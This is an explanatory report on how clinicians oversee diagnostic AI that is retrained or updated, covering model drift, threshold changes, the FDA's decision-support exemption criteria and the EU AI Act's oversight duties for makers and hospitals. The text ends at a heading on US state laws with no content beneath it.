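# Clinician oversight requirements for diagnostic AI that is updated or retrained over time

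## What counts as clinician oversight, and how does diagnostic software change?

Diagnostic AI is software that takes data about a patient, such as a scan, laboratory results or a written history, and produces a statement about what the patient may have. It is usually part of clinical decision support software (CDS), which gives health professionals information or recommendations about prevention, diagnosis or treatment. In *Are clinicians ethically obligated to disclose their use of medical machine learning*, the philosopher Hatherley (2024) writes that decision support makes up the vast majority of medical machine-learning systems on the market. Many of the rules that allow such software to be used in care assume that a clinician will check its output before anyone acts on it. Makers continue to change the software after hospitals install it, by retraining models on newer data, moving the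 cut-off at which a score triggers an alarm, or replacing the underlying model.

*Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (Kelly, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) evaluated one image reader, a Google system that takes the four standard X-ray views of the breasts and computes a score for the suspicion of cancer. If the score passes a threshold, called the operating point, the system recommends recalling the woman for further tests and marks the suspicious regions. Other products show the clinician more detailed scores. The version of the commercial program Transpara described in *Can artificial intelligence reduce the interval cancer rate in mammography screening?* scores each suspicious region from 1 to 100, marks the regions above a level that the user can set (60 by default), and gives the whole examination a score from 1 to 10.

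A text-based tool for differential diagnosis lists conditions that could explain a patient's symptoms, based on what a doctor types in. Hatherley (2025), in *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making*, imagines the simplest case, in which a doctor enters three findings and the system returns a diagnosis. A radiologist using imaging software can look at the same image as the software, but a doctor using a text tool has already chosen which findings to enter and must test the answer against the patient and medical knowledge.

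### Forms of oversight, from strictest to loosest

Under the strictest arrangement, the clinician records an opinion before seeing the software's result. UK breast screening already uses two human readers for every mammogram and a panel that arbitrates disagreements. Kelly and colleagues simulated a workflow in which software replaced the second reader. The first reader gave an opinion without seeing the software's result, and people settled any disagreement between the two. In the simulation, this cut human reads before arbitration by 46% but raised arbitration reads by 60%. In a live trial of the same system, the software typically finished about 18 minutes after the screen, and the first human read came about two days later. A service that wants an independent human opinion therefore has to hide the software's result until the reader has recorded one.

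More commonly, the clinician sees the output while still forming a view and can accept, change or reject it. Under this arrangement, called sign-off, nothing reaches the patient until the clinician accepts it. Computer-aided detection tools, on sale since the early 2000s, work this way, marking a region for a doctor to inspect. The weakness of sign-off is automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on an automated suggestion.

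Oversight becomes looser when the software's output takes effect unless a clinician overrides it. *Autonomous reporting of 'normal' chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* (Nash, Vaz and colleagues, 2026) proposes such a workflow for the UK, where the law currently requires a human to sign every imaging report. Software would report an X-ray as normal, and the clinician looking after the patient could ask a radiologist to review it. That clinician sees both the report and the patient, and would need a reason to doubt the report. The reason may be something the software did not take into account. For example, a lifelong smoker with a cough and weight loss may need a CT scan even when the chest X-ray really is normal.

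A clinician who audits a sample sees cases only after the fact. Nash and colleagues suggest that radiologists report a random selection of the X-rays that the software classified as normal, because the usual comparison of one radiologist's report with another's is impossible once radiologists leave the process. An audit can reveal a rising error rate and give a hospital grounds to suspend the tool, but it comes too late to stop the errors it finds from reaching patients. It will also miss most errors outside the sample.

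Under the loosest form of oversight, the device acts alone and refers doubtful cases. In September 2026 the Berlin company Vara (2026) announced European certification (a CE mark) for software that reports clearly normal screening mammograms without a radiologist reading them. At least one radiologist still reads all remaining examinations. Such software is an autonomous device, meaning that others may act on its result without a clinician having interpreted the same case. Constantin (2026) reported in *Vara wins world's first CE mark for autonomous breast AI* that Vara puts the share of screening images that turn out normal at around 97%, so most of the workload could be open to automatic clearance. Constantin also pointed out that Vara's headline study had tested a different mode of use. Radiologists see only the images the software has not cleared, and Nash and colleagues worry that those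 who rarely see a normal image may lose some of their confidence in calling one normal.

These forms describe how a product is deployed more than the product itself. Kelly and colleagues list three roles for AI in double-read breast screening (assistant to the readers, independent reader, and triage), and a single product can combine several forms, as Vara's does. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a 2026 review, treats the workload saved by triage as a configuration parameter that the operator sets by choosing the threshold. Whoever chooses the threshold for an autonomous device therefore also decides how many cases a clinician will see.

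### Why a model that worked needs updating

Makers update diagnostic software partly to improve it and partly to stop its performance from declining. The usual cause of decline is dataset shift, a difference between the data developers used to build a model and the data it now processes. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025) distinguishes three kinds. In covariate shift, the inputs change, for example because a hospital buys new scanners. In label shift, the condition becomes more or less common. In concept drift, the link between input and condition changes. Otokiti, Shi and colleagues (2025) give an example that fits concept drift in *A scoping review of AI/ML algorithm updating practices*. A model learns that doctors order a lactate test when they suspect sepsis, but then a new policy makes the test routine, so an order no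 longer indicates that a doctor suspects sepsis.

The US Veterans Health Administration's Care Assessment Needs score estimates a veteran's chance of being hospitalized or dying within 90 days, so it is a risk score rather than a diagnostic tool. In January 2019, the agency deployed a version that developers had trained on records from 2016. Kolla, Linn and colleagues (2025), in *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm*, applied that version's original formula to more than five million veterans a year and compared the scores with actual hospitalizations and deaths. The table converts their percentages for the first and last years into counts per 10,000 veterans, treating the highest-scoring tenth as flagged.

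| Per 10,000 veterans | Scored in 2016 | Scored in 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, outcome occurred (true positives) | 182 | 142 |
| Flagged, no outcome (false positives) | 817 | 857 |
| Not flagged, outcome occurred (false negatives) | 194 | 154 |
| Not flagged, no outcome (true negatives) | 8,805 | 8,845 |
| Outcomes to expect from the average score | about 370 | about 370 |

Four measures come out of these counts:

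- Sensitivity is the share of people with the outcome whom the software flags. In 2016 that was 182 out of 376, or 48%, and in 2020 it was again 48%.
- Specificity is the share of people without the outcome whom the software leaves alone. It stayed between 91% and 92%.
- Positive predictive value is the share of flagged people who turn out to have the outcome. It fell from about 18% to about 14%. (Negative predictive value is the matching figure for people without a flag, and it rose slightly, to 98%.)
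- Calibration is the agreement between predicted risk and observed frequency. The scores implied about 370 outcomes in both years. In 2016 there were 376, which is close, and in 2020 there were 296.

Kolla and colleagues reported 18,288 additional false positives. They found no significant drift between 2016 and 2018; the inputs shifted mostly around the start of the COVID-19 pandemic. Their counts show that predictive value fell because there were fewer outcomes to find, while the tool still flagged a tenth of veterans and detected the same share of outcomes. A flagged veteran's chance of having the outcome fell from nearly one in five to one in seven, although the software had not been updated. A retrained model with the same sensitivity and the same quota of flags would have lost just as much predictive value.

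Google's mammography system had a different fault, which lay in its recall threshold. Kelly and colleagues set the threshold using historical data, mostly from 2016, and then ran the system at two London screening services from late 2023 as a shadow test, on live cases but with no influence on care. After about two weeks, the software was recommending recall for 11.3% of women at one service and 12.3% at the other, compared with 3.8% and 5.3% for the first human reader. It could still rank cancers above normal cases, but the threshold did not suit the newer images and population. The team changed the threshold without changing the model, and the recall rates fell to 6.7% and 10%. The team had aimed for no more than two percentage points above the human reader, and the second service was still well outside that target.

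Moving a threshold to raise sensitivity lowers specificity, and vice versa. For autonomous reporting of chest X-rays, Nash and colleagues cite studies with sensitivity above 99% but specificity between 28% and 67%. At those settings, between a third and nearly three quarters of the normal X-rays would still go to a radiologist.

It is harder to say how often deployed models decay. *High Time for Pathology AI*, a 2026 review, describes decay as a risk rather than an inevitability, and retraining as one option once a department has found the cause. Clinicians can't easily notice decay from individual cases. Kelly and colleagues found that real drift was hard to tell from chance because results varied so much from week to week and so few of the women screened had cancer.

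### Kinds of update

For oversight purposes, an update is any change that can alter the software's outputs or what they mean. Six things can change.

Retraining changes a model's weights, the internal numbers set by training. A new commercial version may combine new weights with other changes, and the only sure way to learn the effect is to run both versions on the same cases. Larsen et al. (2026), in *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model*, compared two versions of Transpara this way on 117,709 Norwegian screening examinations. Recalibration changes less. Otokiti and colleagues explain that its simplest form adjusts one constant in the model to match a new frequency of the condition and assumes that each risk factor matters as much as before. Applied to the veterans' score, this would bring the predicted 370 outcomes down towards 296 without changing the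 ranking of patients. A threshold change leaves the scores the same and changes only which of them lead to action.

The input pipeline covers everything that happens to the data before the model receives it. Kelly and colleagues found that, among mammography machines from a single manufacturer, the software recalled 10.9% of women imaged on a newer machine and 6.3% of those imaged on an older one. Processing settings may matter too, and Mackenzie, Loveland and colleagues (2026), in *A National Audit of Mammography Systems Settings*, checked UK machines for such differences. An interface update doesn't change the calculation, but it might change the information a clinician sees, for example by hiding the marks on an image or replacing a score out of 100 with a coloured label. Lastly, a maker may have built its product on someone else's general-purpose model, such as a large language model,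 that wasn't designed for a single medical use. Replacing that model can change every answer at once.

Different parties start different types of change. Makers usually start retraining. A hospital may adjust a threshold, buy a scanner or replace its patient-record system, and it may not think of a new scanner or record system as a change to its AI. The supplier of a general-purpose model can make a change that neither the maker nor the hospital asked for.

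Diagnostic software can also differ between sites. Hatherley distinguishes change over time in one system from variation between copies that hospitals update separately on their own data. With such copies, a doctor who works at two hospitals could enter identical findings into what looks like the same product and get two different diagnoses. Local thresholds have a similar but milder effect, and they can be deliberate. Vara's monitoring system, for example, sets a separate operating point for each site and tracks changes in the mammography hardware, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *Vara nets CE certification for autonomous breast screening AI triage*.

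The pace of change depends on whether a model is locked or adaptive. A locked model gives the same output for the same input until its maker releases a new version. An adaptive model keeps learning in use, so it has no clear moment of update. In 2024 Hatherley described locked systems as the only kind eligible for approval by leading regulators such as the US Food and Drug Administration. Even when a model is locked, the thresholds, scanners and patients around it can change, as they did in London.

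Oversight rules rarely distinguish between these changes. A rule that a clinician must approve each output, for example, applies in the same way before and after an update. Makers can release some updates without new regulatory review. In the United States, they can do this under a change control plan that the regulator has authorised in advance. Clinicians may not know that the software has changed, or may see a different answer and be unable to say why, which Hatherley calls update opacity. Yet Nash and colleagues note that the instructions for commercial radiology AI typically make the professional who uses it responsible for all resulting decisions. Clinicians' skill at catching one version's mistakes may not carry over to the next version.

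## When does US device law rely on the clinician checking the advice?

US law exempts some diagnostic software from medical-device regulation, but only if its maker intends clinicians to be able to check the basis of its advice. Congress created this exemption in December 2016, when the 21st Century Cures Act added section 520(o) to the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), a guidance document from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), explains how the agency currently interprets the exemption. The FDA revised the document on 6 January 2026 and reissued it with a small correction on 29 January. Guidance isn't binding, but makers use it to predict what the agency will enforce.

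Section 520(o)(1)(E) exempts decision support software functions that meet four criteria. A function that meets all four is non-device CDS, and its maker doesn't need FDA's permission to sell it. Failing any of them makes the function device CDS. A single product can contain both kinds. GovInfo's *Title 21—Food and Drugs § 360j* bars FDA from regulating the exempt part of such a product as a device, but allows it to consider how that part affects the rest.

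### Criteria 1 to 3: the data and the advice

Criterion 1 excludes software that acquires, processes or analyses a medical image, a signal from a laboratory testing device, or a pattern or signal from equipment that measures the body. FDA reads "medical image" broadly to include X-rays, pathology slides, pictures of skin, and even ordinary photographs that software analyses for a medical purpose. A pattern is a series of repeated measurements, such as the readings of a continuous glucose monitor, whereas a single glucose result from a laboratory is ordinary medical information. The line between the two is unclear. In its examples, FDA treats hourly pulse and oxygen readings as a pattern but does not object to daily ones on that ground.

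Software that reads mammograms is therefore always a device, even if a radiologist checks every image. Software that works from the radiologist's written report of the same mammogram may be exempt. A radiologist can look again at the images the software read, so ease of checking doesn't explain the distinction. FDA gives little reason for it beyond the wording of the statute and its long history of regulating image and signal software.

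Under Criterion 2, exempt software may use medical information about a patient or general medical information such as clinical guidelines. Symptoms, laboratory results and discharge summaries all qualify. So does a summary of what a regulated device found, such as the number of marks that detection software placed on a scan. An exempt tool can therefore depend on a regulated one, and an update to the detection software could change the exempt tool's advice even if the exempt tool itself stays the same. FDA also expects "well-understood and accepted sources", such as peer-reviewed studies, to support the information's relevance. The law firm Covington points out that FDA hasn't explained how this expectation applies to new kinds of data or proprietary algorithms.

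Under Criterion 3, the software must support or provide recommendations to a health professional, so software that advises patients does not qualify. FDA's definition of a health professional includes nurses, social workers and technologists, so the person checking a diagnosis need not be a doctor. The recommendation must also leave the professional a choice. A list of possible diagnoses, ranked or unranked, is acceptable, but FDA says a specific diagnostic output or directive is not.

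A tool that takes typed symptoms and returns a ranked list of diagnoses can meet these three criteria. It is exempt only if it also meets Criterion 4.

### Criterion 4: enabling independent review

The maker must intend the software to enable the professional to "independently review the basis" for its recommendations, so that the maker does not intend the professional to rely primarily on them. FDA recommends that the software or its labelling provide four kinds of information:

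- what the software is for, which professionals should use it and for which patients;
- which inputs it needs, how to obtain them, why they matter and how good the data must be;
- how the developers built and validated the algorithm, in plain language, including the general method, the data they relied on and the results of clinical studies;
- what is known and unknown about the individual patient, such as missing, corrupted or unexpected input values.

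The development data should let a clinician judge whether the patients in it resemble those in the clinic. The study results should show any groups in which the software performs unevenly or has not been tested. Information on the individual case matters because a tool with good average accuracy can still be wrong about a patient whose key laboratory result is missing. FDA adds that clinicians benefit from seeing how the software applied its logic to the patient in front of them. Makers may use other methods if these also allow independent review.

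One of FDA's examples is a tool that recommends follow-up after reading a patient's record, including the latest mammography report. Its developers trained it on 100,000 cases from 10 clinical sites. It gives clinicians a list of options, the decision isn't urgent, and the labelling identifies the intended users and patients. FDA still classes the tool as a device because it fails Criterion 4. Clinicians can't tell which information the tool took from the record or which variables most influenced its recommendations. They also can't find out whether the developers kept the training and validation data separate, or how the cases varied by site, breast density and ethnicity.

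FDA contrasts this with a tool that suggests follow-up for patients with chronic lung disease based on their age and daily step count. The tool compares the patient's activity over time with that of similar people, explains in plain language how it analyses the steps, and warns about days with missing data. A clinician who knows that the patient was in bed with a sprained ankle that week has enough information to discount the advice.

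Software for urgent decisions fails Criterion 4 however well it explains its advice, because FDA considers a professional facing a critical, time-sensitive decision unlikely to have enough time to review the basis of a recommendation. An alarm for sepsis or stroke is therefore a device even if it uses only the patient's record. FDA links this concern to automation bias, which can lead a user to follow wrong advice (an error of commission) or fail to act because the system gave no prompt (an error of omission). FDA says this bias increases in urgent situations. It considers both the time available and the level of automation when it applies the criterion.

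FDA hasn't defined "time-critical". In *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (2026), the transcript of a town hall for industry held on 11 March, officials said that use in acute care doesn't by itself make software a device, and that even some tools predicting harm within 24 hours may not count as devices. A maker must judge how quickly the clinician will have to decide, which can differ from how soon the patient may be harmed.

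### When the software gives only one answer

In its 2022 guidance, FDA said that software giving a single, specific answer failed Criterion 3. Ropes & Gray's *Is Your Clinical Decision Support Software a Medical Device* (2022) noted that this reading also excluded a risk score for a specific disease. Covington argues that the policy seemed to force developers to list several options even when only one made clinical sense. The National Law Review's *Ringing in the New Year with Digital Health* (2026) reports that critics, including former FDA commissioner Scott Gottlieb, worried that developers would limit their products to avoid regulation.

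FDA kept its reading of Criterion 3 in 2026 but stopped enforcing part of it. If only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets all the other criteria, FDA "intends to exercise enforcement discretion", meaning that it does not intend to apply the device requirements, although the software is still legally a device. The account of the main changes below draws on the comparison in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (Gonzalez and Newberger, 2026) and on the law firms' summaries.

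| Issue | 2022 guidance | January 2026 guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Single recommendation | Fails Criterion 3 | Still fails, but FDA will not enforce device rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria |
| Risk score for a disease | Fails Criterion 3 | The same discretion applies where a single score is clinically appropriate |
| Time-critical advice | Fails Criterion 3 | Fails Criterion 4 |
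| Explanation of the method | Plain-language account of the algorithm's logic or methods | Summary of the general approach, with detail suited to the user |

FDA pairs each example of the new policy with similar software that it would still regulate. In one pair, FDA would not regulate a tool that predicts future cardiovascular events from a patient's weight, smoking history, blood pressure and a blood test. If the maker added data on genetic variants with no established relevance to the recommendation, the tool would fail Criteria 1 and 2. If the original tool instead predicted an event in the next 24 hours, it would fail Criterion 4, because the clinician wouldn't have enough time to consider the basis of the prediction.

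FDA would not enforce device rules against a tool that suggests diagnoses from symptoms, vital signs and laboratory values, provided the maker intends a professional to review, revise and finalise the result. This applies even if the tool gives a single diagnosis when the alternatives are "highly improbable". FDA still regulates software that establishes a definitive diagnosis from medical images or waveforms. Officials explained at the town hall that such software fails Criterion 1 and directs the professional's judgement.

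Lawyers have described this policy differently. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* treats single-recommendation software as potentially non-device CDS, but FDA officials at the town hall repeatedly described it as failing Criterion 3. The distinction matters because FDA can withdraw its enforcement discretion, as Gonzalez and Newberger note. It could then enforce the device rules without any change in the statute or the product.

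FDA has not said how a maker should decide that only one recommendation is clinically appropriate, or how improbable the alternatives must be. Updates make this harder. If a diagnostic tool hides any condition with an estimated probability below 5%, retraining or recalibration could push more conditions under that threshold, so the tool would give a single answer more often. Its intended use would not change, but clinicians would see fewer alternatives and the maker would depend more on FDA's discretion.

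### A test of the maker's intent, not the clinician's conduct

Criterion 4 concerns what the software is for. The exemption covers a function "intended" for the "purpose" of enabling a professional to review the basis of a recommendation, so that it is "not the intent" that the professional rely primarily on it. This wording does not require a clinician to open the explanation, spend a minimum time on it or record an independent opinion.

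FDA sometimes paraphrases the criterion more strongly, for example by saying that exempt software gives enough information that the user "does not rely primarily" on its recommendations. Guidance can't add a duty to the statute, though, even if this wording sounds like a statement about what users do. FDA's examples are also based on expected conditions of use, in which the maker expects the professional to have "sufficient time and training" to assess the evidence. A clinic may schedule its doctors so tightly that they never have that time, and the four criteria contain no check for this.

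FDA also does not routinely ask for proof that clinicians review the advice. It says that developers may in some cases need usability testing to check whether their design meets Criterion 4. At the town hall, officials said they had no specific recommendations on what kind of testing would show this, although FDA may ask for information if it doubts that a product is exempt. Usability testing could show that clinicians can find and understand an explanation, but not how often they read it during a full clinic. Makers judge a product's status themselves at first, and can ask FDA for a determination if they are unsure.

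Section 520(o)(3) of the statute lets FDA treat an exempt software function as a device if it finds that using the function would be reasonably likely to have serious adverse health consequences. FDA must publish its evidence and a proposed order, allow at least 30 days for public comment, and then issue a final order. Among other factors, it must consider how severe the harm could be if the software failed and whether professionals have a "reasonable opportunity" to review the basis for its advice. This last factor is closer to actual working conditions than Criterion 4 is, but FDA must make a separate finding for each function, and the finding doesn't change the clinician's duties.

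FDA does not address what happens when a maker updates an exempt product. It comes closest in a footnote to an example about prescription drugs, where it says that makers should keep the information the software relies on up to date, display its source prominently and give users a way to find the current version. That advice suits a tool that looks up drug labels or guidelines, but it doesn't cover new model weights or telling clinicians that the answer to the same question may have changed.

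Because the exemption under the four criteria depends on the function's purpose and inputs, an update that adds image analysis or turns a long-term prediction into an urgent warning can make exempt software a device. Retraining on newer records may change many outputs without changing the function's purpose or types of input, but it can make the description of the development data and validation results out of date. A clinician who reads the old description would then be reviewing the basis of a version that is no longer in use. The sensible reading is that the maker must update the description along with the model to keep meeting Criterion 4, but FDA hasn't said so.

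Another federal rule partly fills this gap. *The Governance Gap in Clinical AI* (2026), by the company founder Michael Craige in The Regulatory Review, describes a 2023 requirement that developers of certified health-record systems disclose 31 items about each AI tool they supply, including tools outside FDA's control. The items include performance measures and a schedule for maintenance and updates. In January 2026 the Department of Health and Human Services proposed removing these disclosures, citing a lack of demonstrated clinical usefulness, and the proposal was not yet final when Craige wrote in August. Craige replies that the main readers were always hospital purchasers and quality committees, not individual clinicians. Without the disclosures, purchasers and committees would have to investigate each product themselves. His reply is persuasive for updates, because a committee can compare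 versions across many patients, while a clinician with one patient sees only the latest answer.

### How labelling sets the clinician's role for regulated devices

The clinician's role in using a regulated device depends on the device's intended use, which the maker proposes and FDA reviews. The US regulation on medical image analysers covers software that marks suspicious areas on mammograms and other images. It says these products are meant to direct a clinician's attention during reading, not to replace review by a qualified radiologist. Makers must show that the software improves readers' performance, and the labelling must describe the reading protocol and the training users need.

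When a device relies on a clinician to check its advice, the evidence for it comes from testing clinicians together with a particular software version. A clinician may do well with one version because its false alarms are easy to recognise. If the next version makes different mistakes, the original reader study does not cover the combination now in use, even if the maker released the change under an authorised change control plan.

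An autonomous device needs evidence that the software performs well by itself. In April 2018 FDA authorised IDx-DR, which examines photographs of the retina for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the eye caused by diabetes. Staff at a primary care clinic took the photographs, and the software either recommended referral to an eye specialist or advised another screening in 12 months. FDA described it as the first authorised device to give a screening decision without a clinician also interpreting the image or result. In the supporting study of 900 patients at 10 primary care sites, the software correctly identified about 87% of those with more than mild disease and about 90% of those without it.

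Its labelling allowed this independence only for adults with diabetes who had no previous diagnosis of retinopathy, and only with a specified camera. Clinicians still decided whom to test and arranged the referral, but the labelling didn't require them to confirm the reading. FDA later cleared competing systems, including EyeArt in 2020 and AEYE-DS in 2022, so autonomous retinal screening is now an established type of device in the United States. A specialist examines the patients the software refers, but a patient it wrongly clears may have to wait until the next screening. An update that lowered the software's sensitivity would therefore mostly harm patients whom no specialist had examined.

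Neither kind of labelling gives the clinician a legal duty under device law, which regulates makers and largely leaves medical practice to the states. A radiologist who looks only at the regions the software has marked departs from the reading protocol. FDA can act against a maker who promotes the product for that use, but it doesn't supervise the radiologist.

### Objections from makers and from safety researchers

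The Clinical Decision Support Coalition, an industry group, asked FDA in February 2023 to withdraw the 2022 guidance. The coalition argued that FDA had gone beyond the statute and was trying to regulate medical practice (Al-Faruque, 2023, *Industry group petitions FDA to withdraw CDS guidance*). In its view, if software is transparent enough for users to reach their own conclusions, any mistake those users make is a matter for state medical boards. Law professor Barbara Evans argued in a separate petition that the guidance infringed physicians' constitutional right to free speech (Medtech Insight, *CDS Final Guidance Infringes On Free Speech, Professor Says*).

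The coalition is right that the four criteria don't mention time pressure. But its argument assumes that users can reach their own conclusions, and a doctor with minutes to treat a suspected stroke may not have time to read even a full explanation. Time pressure therefore affects whether the software enables review at all. The lack of a clear boundary is harder to defend, since makers have to guess which decisions FDA will consider urgent. Even so, some companies preferred the 2022 guidance to the earlier uncertainty. MedTech Dive reported that Bayesian Health, which makes sepsis detection software, and the Mayo Clinic found the guidance's clarity helpful.

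Cooley objects that physicians make urgent decisions throughout their work and that FDA supports its concern about automation bias with a single aeronautics paper from 2004. The criticism of the citation is fair, but it is a weaker argument against the concern itself, because researchers have since run trials of automation bias with clinicians.

Makers also complained about disclosure. Gonzalez and Newberger write that the 2022 recommendations seemed almost impossible to meet, and that developers couldn't tell how much they had to reveal about proprietary methods. In the 2026 version, FDA accepts a more general summary and warns against overloading users with information. Clinicians are more likely to read a shorter explanation, but it may leave out the detail they need to spot a mistake. Gonzalez and Newberger welcome the change for makers, but they also ask whether FDA has put innovation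 ahead of patient safety, since risk scores and likely diagnoses can harm patients if nobody has validated them properly.

Safety researchers Goodman and Morgan (2026) warn in *After FDA's pivot on clinical AI, we need AI safety research more than ever* that many generative AI tools that would probably have needed FDA's approval under the earlier policy could now reach clinics without it. They argue that making an output explainable and traceable doesn't settle how much information a clinician should get, or when. A long list of diagnoses may lead to unnecessary tests, while a short one may leave out the right answer. FDA's advice to put the most relevant information first partly addresses this, but without testing, a maker can't know which presentation helps clinicians catch errors.

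*From "assistant" to "autonomous"* (2026) raises a more basic objection, that an explanation written by a language model is just more output from the same model and not a reliable account of how it reached its answer. FDA officials said at the town hall that such software may meet Criterion 4 if it sufficiently enables review. If the objection is correct, a clinician would have to check the recommendation against the patient's data and outside sources, and could not treat the model's explanation as evidence.

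*Bridging the gap*, a Viewpoint in *The Lancet Digital Health*, describes health systems that know some of their decision support software falls within FDA's remit but continue as before, because the rules are ambiguous and enforcement is light. A hospital therefore can't assume that a tool without FDA authorisation has met all four criteria. The tool may be exempt, it may be a device for which FDA has chosen not to enforce its requirements, or its maker may have misjudged its status.

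## Which laws require a person to review the output?

Few laws require a clinician to review each output of diagnostic software. Most rules on human oversight instead require the maker to build software that people can oversee (a design duty) or the hospital to appoint and train those people (a staffing duty). The maker and the hospital can meet these duties even if a clinician accepts an output without reading it. Only a review duty requires a professional to examine a particular output, or to make the decision personally, before the output affects a patient.

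Requirements for a person to review the output come mostly from US state statutes and, in the UK, from radiation safety law. The EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to be designed for human oversight and the organizations using them to assign staff to that oversight. The US exemption for decision support software depends on what the maker intends clinicians to be able to check, but doesn't require clinicians to check it.

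### The maker's duty under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, is a general law on AI that applies on top of the EU's regulations on medical devices and laboratory tests. Its strictest rules cover high-risk systems. AI that is a medical device, or a safety component of one, counts as high-risk if device law requires a notified body (an independent certification organisation) to assess the product. Most diagnostic software meets that condition because the medical device regulation requires such an assessment for software that informs diagnostic decisions.

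Article 14 requires makers to design high-risk systems so that people can effectively oversee them while they are in use. Under the official text in the European Commission's *Article 14*, the system must enable its overseers, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it for anomalies and unexpected performance;
- remain aware of automation bias, particularly when the system gives information or recommendations for a human decision;
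- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- intervene in its operation or stop it safely.

The maker can build oversight measures into the product or specify them for the hospital to carry out. In mammography, for example, the software could hide its result until the radiologist has recorded an opinion, or the instructions could call for a second reader. The measures must suit the system's risks, its level of autonomy and the setting.

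Article 14 requires that overseers be able to stay aware of automation bias, but it sets no limit on how often they may follow wrong advice and doesn't expressly require the maker to measure it. A maker might argue that a warning in the manual is enough. A regulator could answer that the article also requires oversight to be effective, and that a warning which changes nobody's behaviour doesn't achieve that. The regulator's reading fits the article's purpose better, but it would be hard to enforce without an agreed test of effectiveness.

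Article 14 requires people to review each output only when a system identifies people remotely from their faces or other biometric data. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it, with exceptions for some police and border uses. Legislators therefore knew how to require a check of each output and chose not to for diagnosis. Even an autonomous device such as Vara's mammography software can comply with the article in principle.

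Article 14 does not mention new versions, but its requirement covers the whole period of use, which implies that each version must allow effective oversight. Article 13 requires the instructions for use to describe any changes that the maker planned at the time of the first assessment, and any maintenance needed, including software updates. Those instructions go to the hospital. Neither article requires anyone to tell the radiologist on duty that an update has changed, for example, how the software marks small lesions.

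### The hospital's duty under the EU AI Act

The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers, the organisations that use a high-risk system, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Deployers must also follow the instructions for use, monitor the system, and keep the logs under their control for at least six months. If a hospital has reason to think using the system as instructed may endanger patients, it must suspend use and inform the supplier and the authorities without undue delay.

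A hospital could meet the staffing duty by appointing trained radiologists as overseers and giving them the power to reject results. The article lets the hospital organise its own staff, sets no minimum reading time and doesn't require a signature on each result. But if the maker's instructions call for a radiologist to confirm every finding, the hospital must take appropriate measures to ensure this happens. For diagnostic software in the EU, a requirement to check each case is therefore more likely to come from the instructions than from the Act, and the maker can rewrite the instructions when it releases a new version.

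Like Article 14, Article 26 doesn't mention updates. But the people a hospital assigns to oversee a system must have the competence they need now, and training from when the hospital bought the product may not provide that if the product has since been updated. The hospital must also keep monitoring the system. If a hospital in the EU saw a live system recall far more women than expected, as Google's did in its London shadow test, it would have to consider whether the system had become a risk to patients.

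The philosophers Ferrario and Hatherley (2026) argue in *Update Opacity* that the Act is too coarse to solve this problem. It requires a new assessment for "substantial modifications", but retraining or recalibrating a model, or changing its interface, can fall short of that threshold and still change how far a clinician should rely on the output. Even when the maker documents a change, the information may be buried in technical files or too detailed to read during acute care. Ferrario and Hatherley also reject announcing every change, because clinicians would soon be overloaded with notices of little value. Their criticism of the Act is sound as far as the text goes, since Article 26 could support retraining staff after a major update but gives a hospital no way to tell which updates are major.

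### When the EU duties will apply to medical devices

Articles 14 and 26 of the EU AI Act will apply to medical devices from 2 August 2028, a year later than the EU had planned. The European Parliament and Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) delayed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready, but left their wording unchanged. Abreu Advogados' *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI* (2026) gives the Omnibus's official number as Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, and Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) dates its entry into force to 27 July 2026.

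Article 4 already obliges makers and hospitals to take measures to support AI literacy among the people who operate AI systems for them. The Omnibus softened this duty, which now expressly doesn't require any individual to reach a specific level of AI literacy. A hospital might satisfy it with a general AI course that doesn't cover the diagnostic software in its own radiology department.

Many products will stay outside Articles 14 and 26 even after August 2028. If a maker lawfully sold at least one unit of a system before that date, it may keep selling the same type and model without meeting the high-risk rules, as long as the design doesn't change significantly. The exemption covers operators, so it also applies to hospitals that use the product. Makers and hospitals must still comply by 2 August 2030 if a system is intended for use by public authorities, which could include publicly run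 hospitals, although the Omnibus doesn't say so.

An update can therefore make both duties apply to a product that was previously exempt. A recital in the original Act treats a significant design change as equivalent in substance to a substantial modification. Retraining that the maker planned from the start may not qualify, so a product could go through many versions without ever being subject to Article 14. The rule also gives makers a reason to launch products before the deadline and to keep later changes small.

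The Commission may narrow the design duty further. By 2 August 2027, it must adopt measures specifying where device law and similar product laws already give equal or better protection, so that the corresponding parts of the AI Act can be limited. It may limit Article 14 but not Article 26. The medical device regulation already requires manufacturers to reduce the risk of use error, but it has no provision on automation bias, so the case for setting aside Article 14's requirement on automation bias looks weak.

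In December 2025 the Commission proposed a revision of the medical device regulations that would also have amended the list of product laws in the EU's AI Act, according to the UK government's *Explanatory Memorandum for COM(2025) 1023*. Gleiss Lutz's *Healthcare and Life Sciences* explains that the change would have moved devices to a part of the list where most of the Act doesn't apply. The Commission would instead have taken the Act's high-risk requirements into account when making detailed rules under device law. Parliament and the Council of member states decided against the move in May 2026. The industry body MedTech Europe reports that Parliament had favoured putting the AI requirements into device law, but that the Council's preference for parallel rules prevailed.

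Team-NB, the association of notified bodies, plays down the effect on makers in its statement *Artificial intelligence*, arguing that they would have faced the same requirements either way because the EU would have copied them into device law. That may be true of the design duty, but the staffing duty is different, because device law mainly regulates makers and Article 26 would no longer have applied to hospitals using diagnostic devices. The same issue could return in the pending revision of the device regulations, which MedTech Europe considers critical to addressing its remaining concerns. RAPS's *EU Parliament’s public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions* reports that the committee largely kept the Commission's proposal. The full Parliament will vote in December, according to Redacción Médica's *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación de los reglamentos* (2026).

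### US states that require a professional to review or decide

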